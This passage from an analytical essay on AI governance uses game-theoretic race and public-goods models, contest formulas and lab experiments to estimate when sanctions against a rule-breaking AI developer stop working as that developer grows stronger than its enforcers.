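| Unsafe developer | 150(1 − p_r) | 75(1 − p_r) |

If everyone is safe, each developer earns 50. If everyone is unsafe, each earns 75(1 − p_r). So safety is better for the developers as a group when p_r is above 1/3, or in general when

$$p_r > 1-\frac{1}{s}$$

That doesn't mean safety will spread. Developers in the model copy whoever earns more. In a population split evenly between the two types, a safe developer averages 25 and an unsafe one 112.5(1 − p_r), so safety does better only if p_r is above 0.78. The general condition is

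$$p_r > 1-\frac{1}{3s}$$

Game theorists call the strategy that wins this even-split comparison risk-dominant. In the equal-strength model's terms, compliance is risk-dominant when the compliance threshold x* is below one half. In the race model, copying is noisy and developers occasionally switch strategies at random, so the population can leave either extreme. However, it spends most of its time at the risk-dominant one.

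The two boundaries divide the possible races into three zones. For s = 1.5 they are:

| Disaster risk p_r | Better for the developers as a group | What copying produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| above 0.78 (compliance zone) | safe | safe |
| 0.33 to 0.78 (dilemma zone) | safe | unsafe |
| below 0.33 (innovation zone) | unsafe | unsafe |

According to Han and colleagues, sanctions are needed only in the dilemma zone. But they judge which outcome is better by the racers' own payoffs. At s = 6, the developers as a group do better by ignoring safety even when the risk of disaster is 80%, because the prize arrives six times as fast. When they spread the losses from a disaster among the racers, the zones for short races stayed the same. If a disaster also hurt people outside the race and their losses were counted, safety would be the better outcome at lower levels of risk.

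Some familiar deterrents fail in this race. Starting out safe and then copying the rival's last move works well in many repeated games, but here the violator is half a step ahead after the first round. Both developers then move at the same speed, so the violator stays ahead and takes the whole prize. Catching violators and taking away their income for the round doesn't help much either. An unsafe developer racing a safe one earns 2.4 a round from its products and 150 from the prize, so losing only the product income barely affects it.

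These results are for short races, in which the prize dwarfs the income from products. If the race takes a million steps to complete, the same prize is worth only 0.01 a round. Developers' choices then depend mainly on product income, monitoring becomes effective, and safe behaviour can become more common than is good for the developers as a group. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this kind of modelling, objects that existing work concentrates on winner-takes-all races, although AI development could take other forms, such as laboratories sharing safety tests or agreeing to distribute extraordinary profits. Under those forms, ordinary fines should have more effect than they do in the short race. More competitors have the opposite effect. In a short race with many developers, the dilemma zone grows until the compliance zone disappears, because it takes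 only one unsafe developer to win.

### Adding punishment

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds a developer that always works safely and punishes any rival that was unsafe in the previous round. Punishing, for instance by refusing to collaborate, cuts the rival's speed by s_β and the punisher's own speed by s_α. These correspond to γ and λ in the equal-strength model. The effect on speed is "constant and fixed over time", so a sanction slows a violator as much in round 90 as in round 2, however far ahead the violator is.

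The simplest case is when the two cuts are equal and smaller than s. The violator covers s steps in the first round, before anyone has punished it, and then has W − s steps left at a speed of s − s_α. The race therefore lasts r rounds, where

$$r = 1+\frac{W-s}{s-s_\alpha} = \frac{W-s_\alpha}{s-s_\alpha}$$

Since both sides slow down by the same amount, the violator still wins. It earns (1 − p_r)B/r per round against a punisher and (1 − p_r)sB/2W against another violator. A punisher gets nothing from the prize when it races a violator, and B/2W when it races another punisher. Punishing is risk-dominant if

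$$(1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{2W}+\frac{B}{r}\right) < \frac{B}{2W}$$

which simplifies to

$$p_r > 1-\frac{1}{s+2W/r}$$

(The preprint prints the last term as 2Wr, but the line before it has 2W/r, which also fits both limiting cases.) If the cut is zero, r is W/s and the condition returns to 1 − 1/(3s). As the cut approaches s, the length of the race grows without limit, the condition approaches 1 − 1/s, and the dilemma zone vanishes.

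With s = 1.5 and both cuts at 1.125, the violator moves at 0.375 steps a round and needs about 264 rounds to finish. The prize is then worth 38 a round to it instead of 150. Safety now wins whenever the disaster risk is above 0.56, instead of 0.78. But the punisher moves backwards at 0.125 steps a round, and the violator still gets the prize.

So punishment here works by making violation less attractive to copy across many races, but it doesn't prevent an unsafe developer from winning a given race. If only one race matters, the sanction causes about 200 rounds of delay, and the developer that ignored safety still wins. The delay could be very valuable if others use it to prepare, but the model doesn't include such preparation.

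Punishment also doesn't eliminate violators permanently. Once they are gone, punishing can drift out of the population, as in Hintze and Adami's simulations. In the dilemma zone, the population cycles between violators, punishers and safe developers who never punish.

### When the violator gets faster

Han and colleagues map their punishment condition with the cut held at a constant fraction of the violator's speed. In such a map the sanction automatically gets stronger as the violator gets faster. A real sanction might not. They don't calculate what happens to a sanction of fixed size, but putting larger values of s into their condition gives the answer. With W = 100 and both cuts fixed at 1.125:

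| Unsafe speed s | Risk above which safety wins, no punishment | Risk above which safety wins, fixed punishment | Share of the dilemma zone that punishment removes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 16% |
| 6 | 0.944 | 0.937 | 7% |

When W is large, the share in the last column is approximately

$$\frac{k}{3-2k}, \qquad k=\frac{s_\alpha}{s}$$

The share of the dilemma zone that a sanction removes depends only on the size of the cut relative to the violator's speed. To keep removing half of the zone, an enforcer has to keep cutting the violator's speed by three-quarters. At s = 6, that is a cut of 4.5, four times the original.

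A disaster risk of 0.7 lies in the dilemma zone at both s = 1.5 and s = 3. At the lower speed, a violator surrounded by punishers earns 11 a round while the punishers earn 50 from racing one another, so nobody has a reason to copy the violator. At s = 3, the same sanction leaves the violator with 57, more than the punishers earn, so even a population of only punishers would not stay that way. A violator also earns more than a punisher when racing other violators (45 compared with 0).

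The decline is gradual because this sanction only delays the violator. A sanction that makes the violator lose the race can fail much more suddenly. Suppose a punisher gives up 0.3 of its own speed to take 1 from the violator. At s = 1.5 the punisher then moves at 0.7 and the violator at 0.5, so the punisher wins the prize, and punishing is risk-dominant at any level of disaster risk. Once s passes about 1.7, the violator is faster even after being punished. The disaster risk needed for safety to win jumps from zero to 0.68, and by s = 3 it is 0.86, close to the 0.89 needed without punishment. Because the sanction still works perfectly at s = 1.6, results from that point would give an enforcer no warning that it is close to failing.

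These comparisons are all between separate races. The value of s stays constant during each race, so the figures can't be used to estimate how many months an enforcer has.

### Why expensive punishment can still work

Han and colleagues also find that punishment can work even when it hurts the punisher as much as the violator, which is good news for weak enforcers. In the race, this one-for-one punishment removes half of the dilemma zone at s = 1.5. It isn't enough in the public goods game. With λ and γ both at 0.8 in the five-developer example, the compliance threshold is 0.53, and it stays above one half whenever the two are equal, however large they are.

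The difference comes from how much the punisher has left to lose. A safe developer racing an unsafe one won't get the prize whether it punishes or not. By punishing, it gives up only its share of the product income, so its payoff falls from about 0.6 a round to −1. Once its speed reaches zero, bigger cuts to its speed don't reduce its payoff further.

The model probably understates how much punishment sets back the punisher, because each race has only two entrants and a punisher slows down only in its races against violators. A real laboratory competes with all its rivals at once, so if it halted its own work to slow one of them, it would fall behind the other safe laboratories too. It might also lose staff and investors. The result is more plausible for sanctions that affect only the punisher's dealings with the violator, such as ending a joint project, than for sanctions that slow all of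 the punisher's research.

### Rewards instead of punishment

A developer could also speed up a safe rival. In the reward version, a safe developer adds s_β to the speed of another safe developer and gives up s_α of its own, perhaps by sharing staff or knowledge. Two rewarders racing each other both move at 1 + s_β − s_α, and rewarding is risk-dominant when

$$p_r > 1-\frac{1+s_\beta-s_\alpha}{3s}$$

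Unlike punishment, reward helps only if the recipient gains more than the giver loses. Rewarders are also rare in the simulations, because a safe developer that accepts help without giving any always does better. But they don't need to be common, because they displace violators first, and then safe developers that don't give rewards displace the rewarders.

In the dilemma zone, punishment usually reduced unsafe behaviour at least as much as rewards did. Rewards did better when they were both large and efficient. In one example (s = 1.5, disaster risk 0.75), the giver lost 1.5 and the recipient gained 3. With rewards that large, the population moved from rewarders to ordinary safe developers faster than violators could come back. When Han and colleagues allowed both kinds of incentive at once, punishers displaced rewarders and the outcome was much the same as with punishment alone.

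The formula also implies another advantage of rewards, which Han and colleagues don't mention. As violators get faster, a fixed reward loses effect more slowly than a fixed sanction. Suppose the giver loses 0.5 and the recipient gains 1.5. At s = 1.5, safety then wins above a risk of 0.56, the same threshold as with the sanction of 1.125. At s = 3, the threshold is 0.78 with the reward and 0.85 with the sanction, and at s = 6 it is 0.89 with the reward and 0.937 with the sanction. The reward removes half of the dilemma zone at all three speeds because it adds to the speed of safe developers, which stays at 1, while the sanction subtracts from a speed that keeps rising.

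Rewards also eventually stop being enough as s rises. In the race with a disaster risk of 0.7, the sanction stops being enough at about s = 1.9 and the reward at about s = 2.2. The reward is much more efficient than the one-for-one sanction, so the comparison is only about how quickly each loses its effect.

### Punishing too much

In the innovation zone, strong punishment that takes little from the punisher makes safe development spread even though developers as a group would earn more by taking the risk. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. At s = 1.5, a punisher that gives up 0.3 to take away 1 wins its races against violators even when the disaster risk is close to zero. Rewards don't cause over-regulation, because violators can still displace the ordinary safe developers who take over from rewarders.

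They conclude that rewards are better when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and that punishment is better when it is clear early on that the risk is high. That advice depends on how they measure welfare. If they counted harm to outsiders, the innovation zone would shrink, and some of what they call over-regulation would be justified.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose a way around the problem. Before the race, each developer can pledge to work safely. If both pledge, a developer who breaks the promise faces punishment. Developers who openly refuse to pledge are not punished. In the simulations, developers who refused and took risks prevailed when the disaster risk was low, and developers who pledged and punished prevailed at intermediate risks. Unsafe behaviour in the dilemma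 zone was less common than with unconditional punishment. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing. Without pledges, punishment by the institution caused over-regulation, as punishment by developers did.

Violators in the dilemma zone pledge rather than refuse because refusing would give them no speed advantage over the pledging developers, who drop their own precautions when a rival refuses. Using a threat to be unsafe to promote safety is uncomfortable, but Han and colleagues report similar safety outcomes in a variant where these developers keep their precautions even when a rival refuses. The punishment for breaking a pledge again cuts speed by a fixed amount, so a fast enough pledge-breaker could outgrow it. Pledge-breakers already survive in some of the simulations where punishment is inefficient.

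### Letting strength accumulate

In all of these races, the violator's lead grows with each round, by half a step over a safe rival when s = 1.5. The lead doesn't make the violator stronger, though, because even 30 steps ahead it is no faster and no harder to punish. In the PLoS ONE version of the incentives paper, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that rich and poor companies may move at different speeds even when they follow the same strategy. They leave this to future work, along with developers who change speed during a race.

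Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, introduce a different kind of inequality by placing the developers in networks where a few have many connections and most have few. Under almost all the conditions they tested, unsafe behaviour is less common in these networks than in populations where everyone has the same number of connections. The researchers suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by concentrating on a minority of its members. But developers in these simulations don't gain connections by breaking the rules, so the result doesn't show what happens when the most influential developer is also the one that outgrew its enforcers.

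Several newer papers have the same limitation. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play the race in pairs, without sanctions and with speeds fixed at 1 and 1.5. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends that game to language models and to races between more than two companies, again with fixed speeds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats its two racers as identical. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) lets one country be more capable than the other, but the two play only once, and the paper lists a game that unfolds over time as future work.

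The experiment suggests a drawback of punishing that the race model leaves out. Players who had fallen behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead. Since punishing slows the punisher down, it could cause a rule-keeper to fall behind and become more tempted to break the rules. The evidence for this is thin. Nobody in the experiment could punish, neither preregistered hypothesis was supported, and the link with race position was statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). The rival's last move was a much more reliable predictor than race position, as players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their rival had done so.

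*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models an arms race between cyber attackers and the institutions they target. Both sides invest to build capability, which carries over into later stages of the conflict. However, the attackers don't gain strength by breaking an agreed safety rule, and the defenders protect themselves without punishing anyone. To apply the model to AI developers, a modeller would have to make a violator's growth depend on the violation and make sanctions weaker as the violator grows.

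## Calculating when sanctions stop working

Unlike the race models, the equal-strength model can show when a sanction will stop working. This requires one rule for how relative strength affects what a sanction does and another for how relative strength changes over time. No published model seems to combine the two for AI development, so the calculation here is original, and its dates are illustrations rather than forecasts.

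### The recovery and deterrence limits

Suppose that doubling a violator's relative strength, ρ, doubles the punishment cost and halves the sanction force:

$$\lambda = 0.1\rho \qquad\qquad \gamma = \frac{0.8}{\rho}$$

At ρ = 1 these are the values in the five-developer example. Lanchester's linear law produces a cost that rises like this, and the subversion ceiling produces a force that falls like this. Putting both into the threshold formula from Feng and colleagues, with N = 5 and r = 4, gives

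$$x^* = \frac{2\rho^2+\rho}{2\rho^2+16}$$

| Relative strength ρ | Punishment cost λ | Sanction force γ | Compliance threshold x* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Compliance recovers only if the share of actors complying is above x*. The recovery limit is the relative strength at which x* catches up with that share, so it depends on how many comply now. For a share x, it is the positive solution of

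$$2(1-x)\rho^2+\rho-16x=0$$

When 80% of actors comply, the recovery limit is about 4.5. Above that limit, compliance falls even though the compliant actors still punish everyone who breaks the rules. The limit is 2.4 when 50% comply, 6.3 when 90% do and 12.6 when 99% do.

At full compliance the equation gives ρ = 16, which is the deterrence limit. It also follows directly from the payoffs. A developer that breaks the rules while the other four keep them saves 0.2 (the unit it would have contributed, minus the 0.8 it would have got back) and loses γ to each of the four. Breaking the rules pays once 4γ is less than 0.2, or in general when

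$$\gamma < \frac{1-r/N}{N-1}$$

The deterrence limit doesn't depend on the punishment cost, because when everyone complies there is nobody to punish. If λ stayed at 0.1 while γ fell, the recovery limit at 80% compliance would rise from 4.5 to 9.1, but the deterrence limit would still be 16. If γ stayed at 0.8 while λ rose, the recovery limit would be 29.5 and there would be no deterrence limit. Paying enforcers' expenses can therefore help restore compliance, but it can't make sanctions deter a violator they barely affect.

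However, at ρ = 16 each complier would give up 1.6 to punish a single violator, more than the one unit it contributes to the common pool, and it might well refuse. In practice, deterrence could therefore fail before ρ reaches 16, and λ would matter after all.

### From strength to dates

If the violator's strength grows faster than the enforcer's by a constant rate g, then ρ grows exponentially from its starting value ρ₀, and the time until it reaches a limit is

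$$T = \frac{\ln(\rho_{\text{limit}}/\rho_0)}{g}$$

The growth advantage g is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the doubling time of ρ. Starting from equality, with 80% complying:

| ρ doubles every | Months to recovery limit | Months to deterrence limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 26 | 48 |
| 4 months | 8.7 | 16 |

It is easy to overestimate g, which is how much faster the violator's strength grows than the enforcer's. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* reports that many measures of AI investment, performance and adoption double every few months. But if the enforcer's strength doubles as often as the violator's, g is zero and the window never closes.

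If a violator begins 1.5 times as strong as the enforcer instead of equally strong, it reaches both limits seven months sooner when ρ doubles yearly, and a little over two months sooner when ρ doubles every four months.

How steeply sanctions weaken matters as much as how fast the violator grows. If the exponents on ρ are halved, to give λ = 0.1√ρ and γ = 0.8/√ρ, then √ρ rather than ρ has to reach 4.5 and 16, so ρ has to reach about 21 and 256. Squaring a number doubles its logarithm, so both times double when starting from equality. They become 52 and 96 months if ρ doubles every year, or 17 and 32 months if it doubles every four months. Halving the uncertainty about those exponents would improve the estimate as much as halving the uncertainty about g.

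Contest formulas give different dates again. If λ stays at 0.1 and the enforcer wins with probability 1/(1 + ρᵐ), then γ = 1.6/(1 + ρᵐ). With yearly doubling and 80% compliance:

| How sanctions weaken | Recovery limit | Deterrence limit | Months to each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| λ = 0.1ρ, γ = 0.8/ρ | 4.5 | 16 | 26 and 48 |
| λ = 0.1√ρ, γ = 0.8/√ρ | 21 | 256 | 52 and 96 |
| ratio contest, m = 1 | 17 | 31 | 49 and 59 |
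| ratio contest, m = 2 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 25 and 30 |

In the contest with m = 2, the two limits are only five months apart. An enforcer that noticed falling compliance after the recovery limit had passed would have very little time before sanctions stopped deterring anyone.

### How long a violation can stay hidden

The deterrence limit also sets a maximum detection delay, the time a violator grows before enforcers notice and act. An undetected violator goes unpunished and grows at the full rate g. If it has passed the deterrence limit when enforcers find it, even unanimous punishment takes away less than the violator gains. With the original formulas and a start from equality, the whole delay, including time to gather proof and impose the sanction, must be under 48 months if ρ doubles yearly, or 16 months if ρ doubles every four months. At lower compliance, the recovery limit applies and enforcers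 have less time.

An eleven-month delay, about as long as Virginia and Oregon took to sue over Grok, would leave a violator at ρ = 1.9 with doubling every year, or at ρ = 6.7 with doubling every four months. In the faster case, compliance would recover only if more than 91% of actors complied.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) contains the closest published model of this delay. In the model, two countries agree to pause frontier AI development when the follower is six months behind the leader. Both keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. After a year of honest compliance it would need only 8.6 months, because it would start with more chips, and after two years 5.7 months. By then the leader has less than half as long to respond, even though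 the capability gap hasn't changed and nobody has broken the agreement. If detecting and responding to a violation takes ten months, the leader can act in time at the start of the pause but not after a year.

Gan also works out when the countries would stop finding the agreement worthwhile. Inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, so they catch it within a response window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). To deter cheating, the rate has to satisfy

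$$m \ge \frac{\xi}{w}, \qquad \xi=\ln\frac{\mathcal{T}-\mathcal{R}}{\mathcal{C}-\mathcal{R}}$$

where 𝒯 is the payoff from cheating without an answer, 𝒞 the payoff from cooperating and ℛ the payoff from an open race. The example sets these at 3.2, 2.5 and 1.0, which makes ξ about 0.38. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and monitoring costs it 27m, so neither will pay for more than 0.056 discoveries a month. The window therefore has to be at least 6.9 months long, and it falls below that after 18.9 months. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. If restarting takes two months, cooperation lasts only to month 10.9.

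No evidence supports those payoffs or the cost of monitoring, which Gan states are chosen inputs. At the minimum rate of monitoring needed to deter cheating in this model, a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time, but it would do no better on average than if it had cooperated.

The punishment is a return to open racing. If the violation is discovered in time, this restores the same payoffs however far the violator has got, so the cost and force of a sanction in the model don't depend on the violator's strength. Gan does check whether the victim would carry out the punishment. When he replaces the example's mild risks with those of the underlying AI scenario, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and the leader would rather let a cheater win than restart the race. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months, once safety research during the pause has made a race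 less deadly. The developer asked to give up 1.6 to punish somebody faces the same problem.

Together, the two calculations suggest that enforcers should keep revising the detection deadline after they sign an agreement. If unused computing power is piling up, an actor who breaks the rules later will grow faster from the first day.

### When growth itself speeds up

A constant g may be the wrong assumption for AI. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, considers economies whose growth rate rises as they get bigger. In recent history countries have doubled their output about every 30 years, and two countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. But once AI and robots can do all human work, a country could spend its output on more workers of this kind, who would produce more output, and so on. Davidson represents this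 with a hyperbolic formula:

$$Y(t)=\frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the speed of growth. Output becomes infinite at t = 1/(kY₀), the singularity. No real economy can produce infinite output, and Davidson expects growth to stop when technology reaches its limits, so the formula is useful only for the period before the singularity. A country that starts larger reaches its singularity sooner.

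Suppose strength grows in this way for violators and enforcers alike. If τ is the fraction of the time to the violator's singularity that has passed, then

$$\rho = 1+\frac{\rho_0-1}{1-\tau}$$

A violator that starts 1.5 times as strong is only twice as strong halfway through the period. It passes the recovery limit for 80% compliance after 86% of the period, and the deterrence limit after 97%.

An enforcer watching this process could greatly overestimate the time left. Suppose the singularity is five years away. In the first 30 months, ρ rises from 1.5 to 2, which looks like a doubling time of about six years. An enforcer who extended that trend would then expect to reach the recovery limit in another seven years and the deterrence limit in 18 years, when they are actually 21 and 28 months away.

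Two sides with the same size and the same k grow at the same rate, so a violator that starts level with its enforcers can outgrow them only if breaking the rules gives it an initial lead or a larger k. If the two sides start equal and the violator's k is 1.5 times the enforcers', the limits fall at 91% and 98% of the way to the violator's singularity. Davidson is interested in outgrowing the world partly because a country could do it without violating any international norm, and he is not writing about rule-breakers.

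He considers several objections, and the one from trade favors enforcers. Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single large economy, so their growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. If the United States, which produces about a quarter of the world's output, stopped trading while the other countries kept trading among themselves, they would outgrow it. In the formula, its strength relative to the bloc would fall from 1/3 to 1/5 by the time the bloc was halfway to its own singularity. Excluding a violator from trade would then become a stronger sanction over time, provided the enforcers have more than half of the world's output and stay united.

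Enforcers might not have enough of the world's output for sanctions to work. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise could take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half. No country makes everything it needs, and a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. But a cut that hits both sides equally leaves their relative output, ρ, unchanged, and Davidson thinks a country whose economy doubled every year, or every week, might accept such a cut.

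Keeping a coalition together is also hard. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy, any 51 of them could form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who see this coming might refuse to join the original bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government can stop part of it from breaking away. A coalition of AI enforcers might have neither, and its members could reasonably worry that they would be excluded next.

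### When enforcers copy the violator

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that lagging countries can copy the leader. The leader has to discover each technology, while everyone else can study what it sells or publishes. He argues that OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 was enough to make similar models much easier to build. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services to, say, German factories, which would then build many of the new robots. He tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

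In the simplest version of copying, enforcers reproduce each of the violator's advances after a fixed lag of L months. If the violator's strength doubles every D months, relative strength settles at

$$\rho = 2^{L/D}$$

If the lag is six months and doubling takes a year, ρ stays at 1.4 and the compliance threshold at 0.27, so the window never closes. If doubling takes four months, the same lag gives ρ = 2.8 and a threshold of 0.59, which 80% compliance still exceeds. Lengthening the lag to 12 months at that doubling rate gives ρ = 8, well past the recovery limit.

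An enforcer with a lag of L months is as far behind as one that started equal and then stood still for L months, so the longest lag at which sanctions still work is the same as the closing time from equality. When D is four months, enforcers need to be less than 8.7 months behind to restore compliance from 80%, and less than 16 months behind to deter rule-breaking.

When a violator grows hyperbolically, enforcers who copy it still fall too far behind eventually, but copying delays this until shortly before the singularity. With a fixed lag, ρ is 1 plus the lag divided by the time left before the singularity. If enforcers are six months behind, ρ would pass the recovery limit 1.7 months before the singularity and the deterrence limit about 12 days before it. For the violator that started 1.5 times as strong and five years from its singularity, ρ passes these limits 8.5 months and 2 months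 before the singularity if enforcers don't copy.

Assuming a fixed lag is optimistic, though, because copying requires skills and equipment that a weak enforcer may lack. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib, 2003) compares two patterns of catch-up using data on countries' productivity from 1960 to 1995. Under exponential diffusion, followers catch up faster the further behind they are. Under logistic diffusion, catch-up slows for countries that are too far behind, and they can lose ground permanently. The data fit the logistic pattern better.

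The difference is large here. Let g be the growth advantage without copying and c the rate of copying. One way to write the two patterns, with the level at which ρ settles, is:

| Pattern | Growth rate of ρ | ρ settles at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| exponential | g − c(ρ − 1) | 1 + g/c |
| logistic | g − c(1 − 1/ρ) | c/(c − g), but only if c is above g |

If ρ would double every year without copying, g is 0.69 a year. With c = 1, relative strength settles at 1.7 under exponential diffusion and 3.3 under logistic diffusion, and sanctions keep working in both cases. With c = 0.5, it settles at 2.4 under exponential diffusion but never settles under logistic diffusion. The evidence covers whole economies over decades, so we can't use it to set c for AI companies, but it is a reason to doubt that copying will always hold a violator back.

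Gan's model uses a version of the exponential pattern, in which copying closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month. Enforcers also gain less from copying as they get close, so closing the rest of the gap depends on their own research. This is why the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that is only six months ahead and has stopped advancing.

An enforcer can also obtain a technology without using it widely. Using two centuries of data, Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries' lag behind rich ones in adopting new technologies has shrunk, but the gap in how widely they use them has grown. In their model, these changes account for 80% of the divergence in incomes between rich and poor countries since 1820. Similarly, a regulator might buy a violator's latest model within six months but use it in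 only a few offices. If ρ would be 1.4 with equal use, but the enforcer gets only 30% as much use out of the technology as the violator, ρ is 4.7, just over the recovery limit at 80% compliance.

A single company may find it easier than a country to keep its technology to itself, since a country has to stop competing firms from selling it. Davidson thinks it "plausible" but unlikely that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating its research before its rivals did and then buying most of the world's AI chips. That would give it nearly all of the world's intellectual labour, but it would still need factories and machines. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. To overtake that, a company that acquired $1 trillion of capital and had nine months before rivals caught up would have to double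 its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion.

Davidson initially thought this unlikely, because he expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AI could match human workers. In a later note in the essay, he is less sceptical, since AI might have improved much further by the time the company started building. Throughout, the company would also have to keep the government from intervening, by lobbying, fighting antitrust cases and making officials depend on its services.

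A company can outgrow an enforcer without outgrowing the rest of the world. If it owned half of all physical capital, it would be only as strong as everyone else combined, so ρ would be 1 against a coalition of them all. But against a regulator with a fixed budget, ρ could pass 16 while the company was still a small part of the economy.

### What the calculation holds fixed

The closing-time formula treats the share of compliers as constant while the violators grow, but in the model that share keeps changing. Suppose compliance starts at 80%, ρ starts at 1 and doubles yearly, and a payoff advantage of 1 multiplies the ratio of compliers to violators by about 2.7 each year. Solving the replicator equation step by step shows that compliance is already above 98% when ρ passes 4.5 at 26 months, the closing date the formula gives. Compliance keeps rising until it peaks at about 99% after 44 months,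 then begins to fall. If actors respond a tenth as fast, it peaks at 83% after 28 months. The formula's date is therefore close to right when actors respond slowly and much too early when they respond quickly.

In the faster case, about 99% of actors are still complying when the deterrence limit arrives at 48 months, and compliance doesn't collapse until the eighth year. Anyone who judged the regime by counting compliers would think it was working very well. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes a similar point about governments' power to restrain AI. It argues that nobody currently knows how to recognise a point of no return before passing it, and recommends acting early for that reason.

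Barnett also sorts fifteen ways of losing that power by how hard they are to reverse. He considers the political influence of AI companies and governments' unwillingness to punish violations reversible, but the effects of better algorithms and of existing dangerous models almost impossible to reverse. These are judgements, but they affect how to interpret the limits. A government could bring ρ back down if it rose because a company lobbied well. But if ρ rose because the company trained a powerful model, a sanction might not undo the gain, because nobody yet knows how to verify that every copy of a model is gone.

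Sanctions can still slow further growth, which the formula ignores. If a sanction permanently halved g, it would double both closing times. But a sanction that loses force as the violator grows would also lose its grip on growth. Suppose the growth advantage under sanctions is g(1 − b/ρ), so that

$$\rho(t)=b+(\rho_0-b)e^{gt}$$

With b = 0.5, the sanction removes half of the growth advantage at equality (ρ = 1) but only an eighth of it at ρ = 4. If ρ starts at 1 and would otherwise double every year, this slower growth moves the recovery limit from 26 months to 36 and the deterrence limit from 48 months to 59. With b = 1, the sanction cancels the whole advantage at the start, so ρ never rises. Leaving out this effect therefore underestimates the window, possibly by a lot.

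Another omission works in the opposite direction. The model measures payoffs relative to the violator's size and fixes the saving from breaking the rules at 0.2, but that saving might grow faster than the violator does, for example if a large lead let a developer take over a whole market. If the saving were 0.2ρ, the deterrence limit would drop from 16 to 4, and the recovery limit at 80% compliance from 4.5 to 3. With yearly doubling, the violator would reach these lower limits after 24 and 19 months.

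The formula also assumes that enforcers' effort is fixed. In *Self-organization of punishment in structured populations* (2012), cooperators who see a violator's strategy spread raise their fines, which also reduces their own payoffs further, and the fines gradually fall when violators stop spreading. Suppose enforcers in the five-developer example double their effort once, which doubles both λ and γ at every level of ρ. The deterrence limit rises from 16 to 32, which they would reach a year later if ρ doubles yearly. The recovery limit at 80% compliance rises only from 4.5 to 5.1, a delay of less than two months, because the extra effort hurts the enforcers nearly as much as it helps. Even if they raised their effort in step with ρ, so that γ stayed at 0.8 and deterrence never failed, the recovery limit would be only 5.4.

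## Checking the model against experiments with people

The closing dates assume that people comply more when punishment hurts more, and that enforcers keep punishing violators who have become stronger than they are. Nobody has tested these assumptions on AI developers, but economists and biologists have tested parts of them in experiments, mostly with students playing games for small sums of money.

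When players are equally strong, the results broadly agree with the equal-strength model. The usual experiment is a public goods game in which four people each get the same number of tokens every round. *Growth and inequality in public good provision* (Gächter, Mengel and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known case in which contributions started at 50–60% of tokens and fell to about 10% by the tenth round. Letting players pay to punish one another raised contributions by around 600%. But everyone in that game pays the same price for the same fine, and because players get fresh tokens each round, nobody carries an advantage forward. Experiments that drop either condition have less encouraging results.

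### When one side can punish harder

In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) paired 120 people for games of 50 rounds. Each round, both players chose to cooperate or defect, and then each could pay one unit to punish the other. A weak player's punishment took one unit from the target, and a strong player's took four. Everyone played one game against a partner of the same type and one against a partner of the other type. Defecting always earned two units more than cooperating, so one punishment from a strong player more than cancelled the gain, while one from a weak player cancelled only half of it.

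This design varies the sanction force γ and holds the punishment cost λ fixed, so it tests whether harder punishment produces more compliance. Harder punishment did not. Weak players who had defected against a cooperating partner switched to cooperation 43% of the time if the partner did not punish them and 35% if the partner did, which is no clear difference. When both players were strong, the rate was 71% without punishment and 22% with it. The partner's behaviour mattered much more. Defectors switched 48% of the time when their partner had cooperated and 10% when their partner had also defected. However, players chose when to punish, so the defectors they punished may already have been more stubborn.

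Players also retaliated in 21–24% of cases when a strong partner punished them, but never when a weak partner did. This is better for weak enforcers than in Powers and colleagues' model, where strong violators can retaliate. But the experiment had only 107 opportunities for retaliation, and the pattern didn't appear again in the next experiment.

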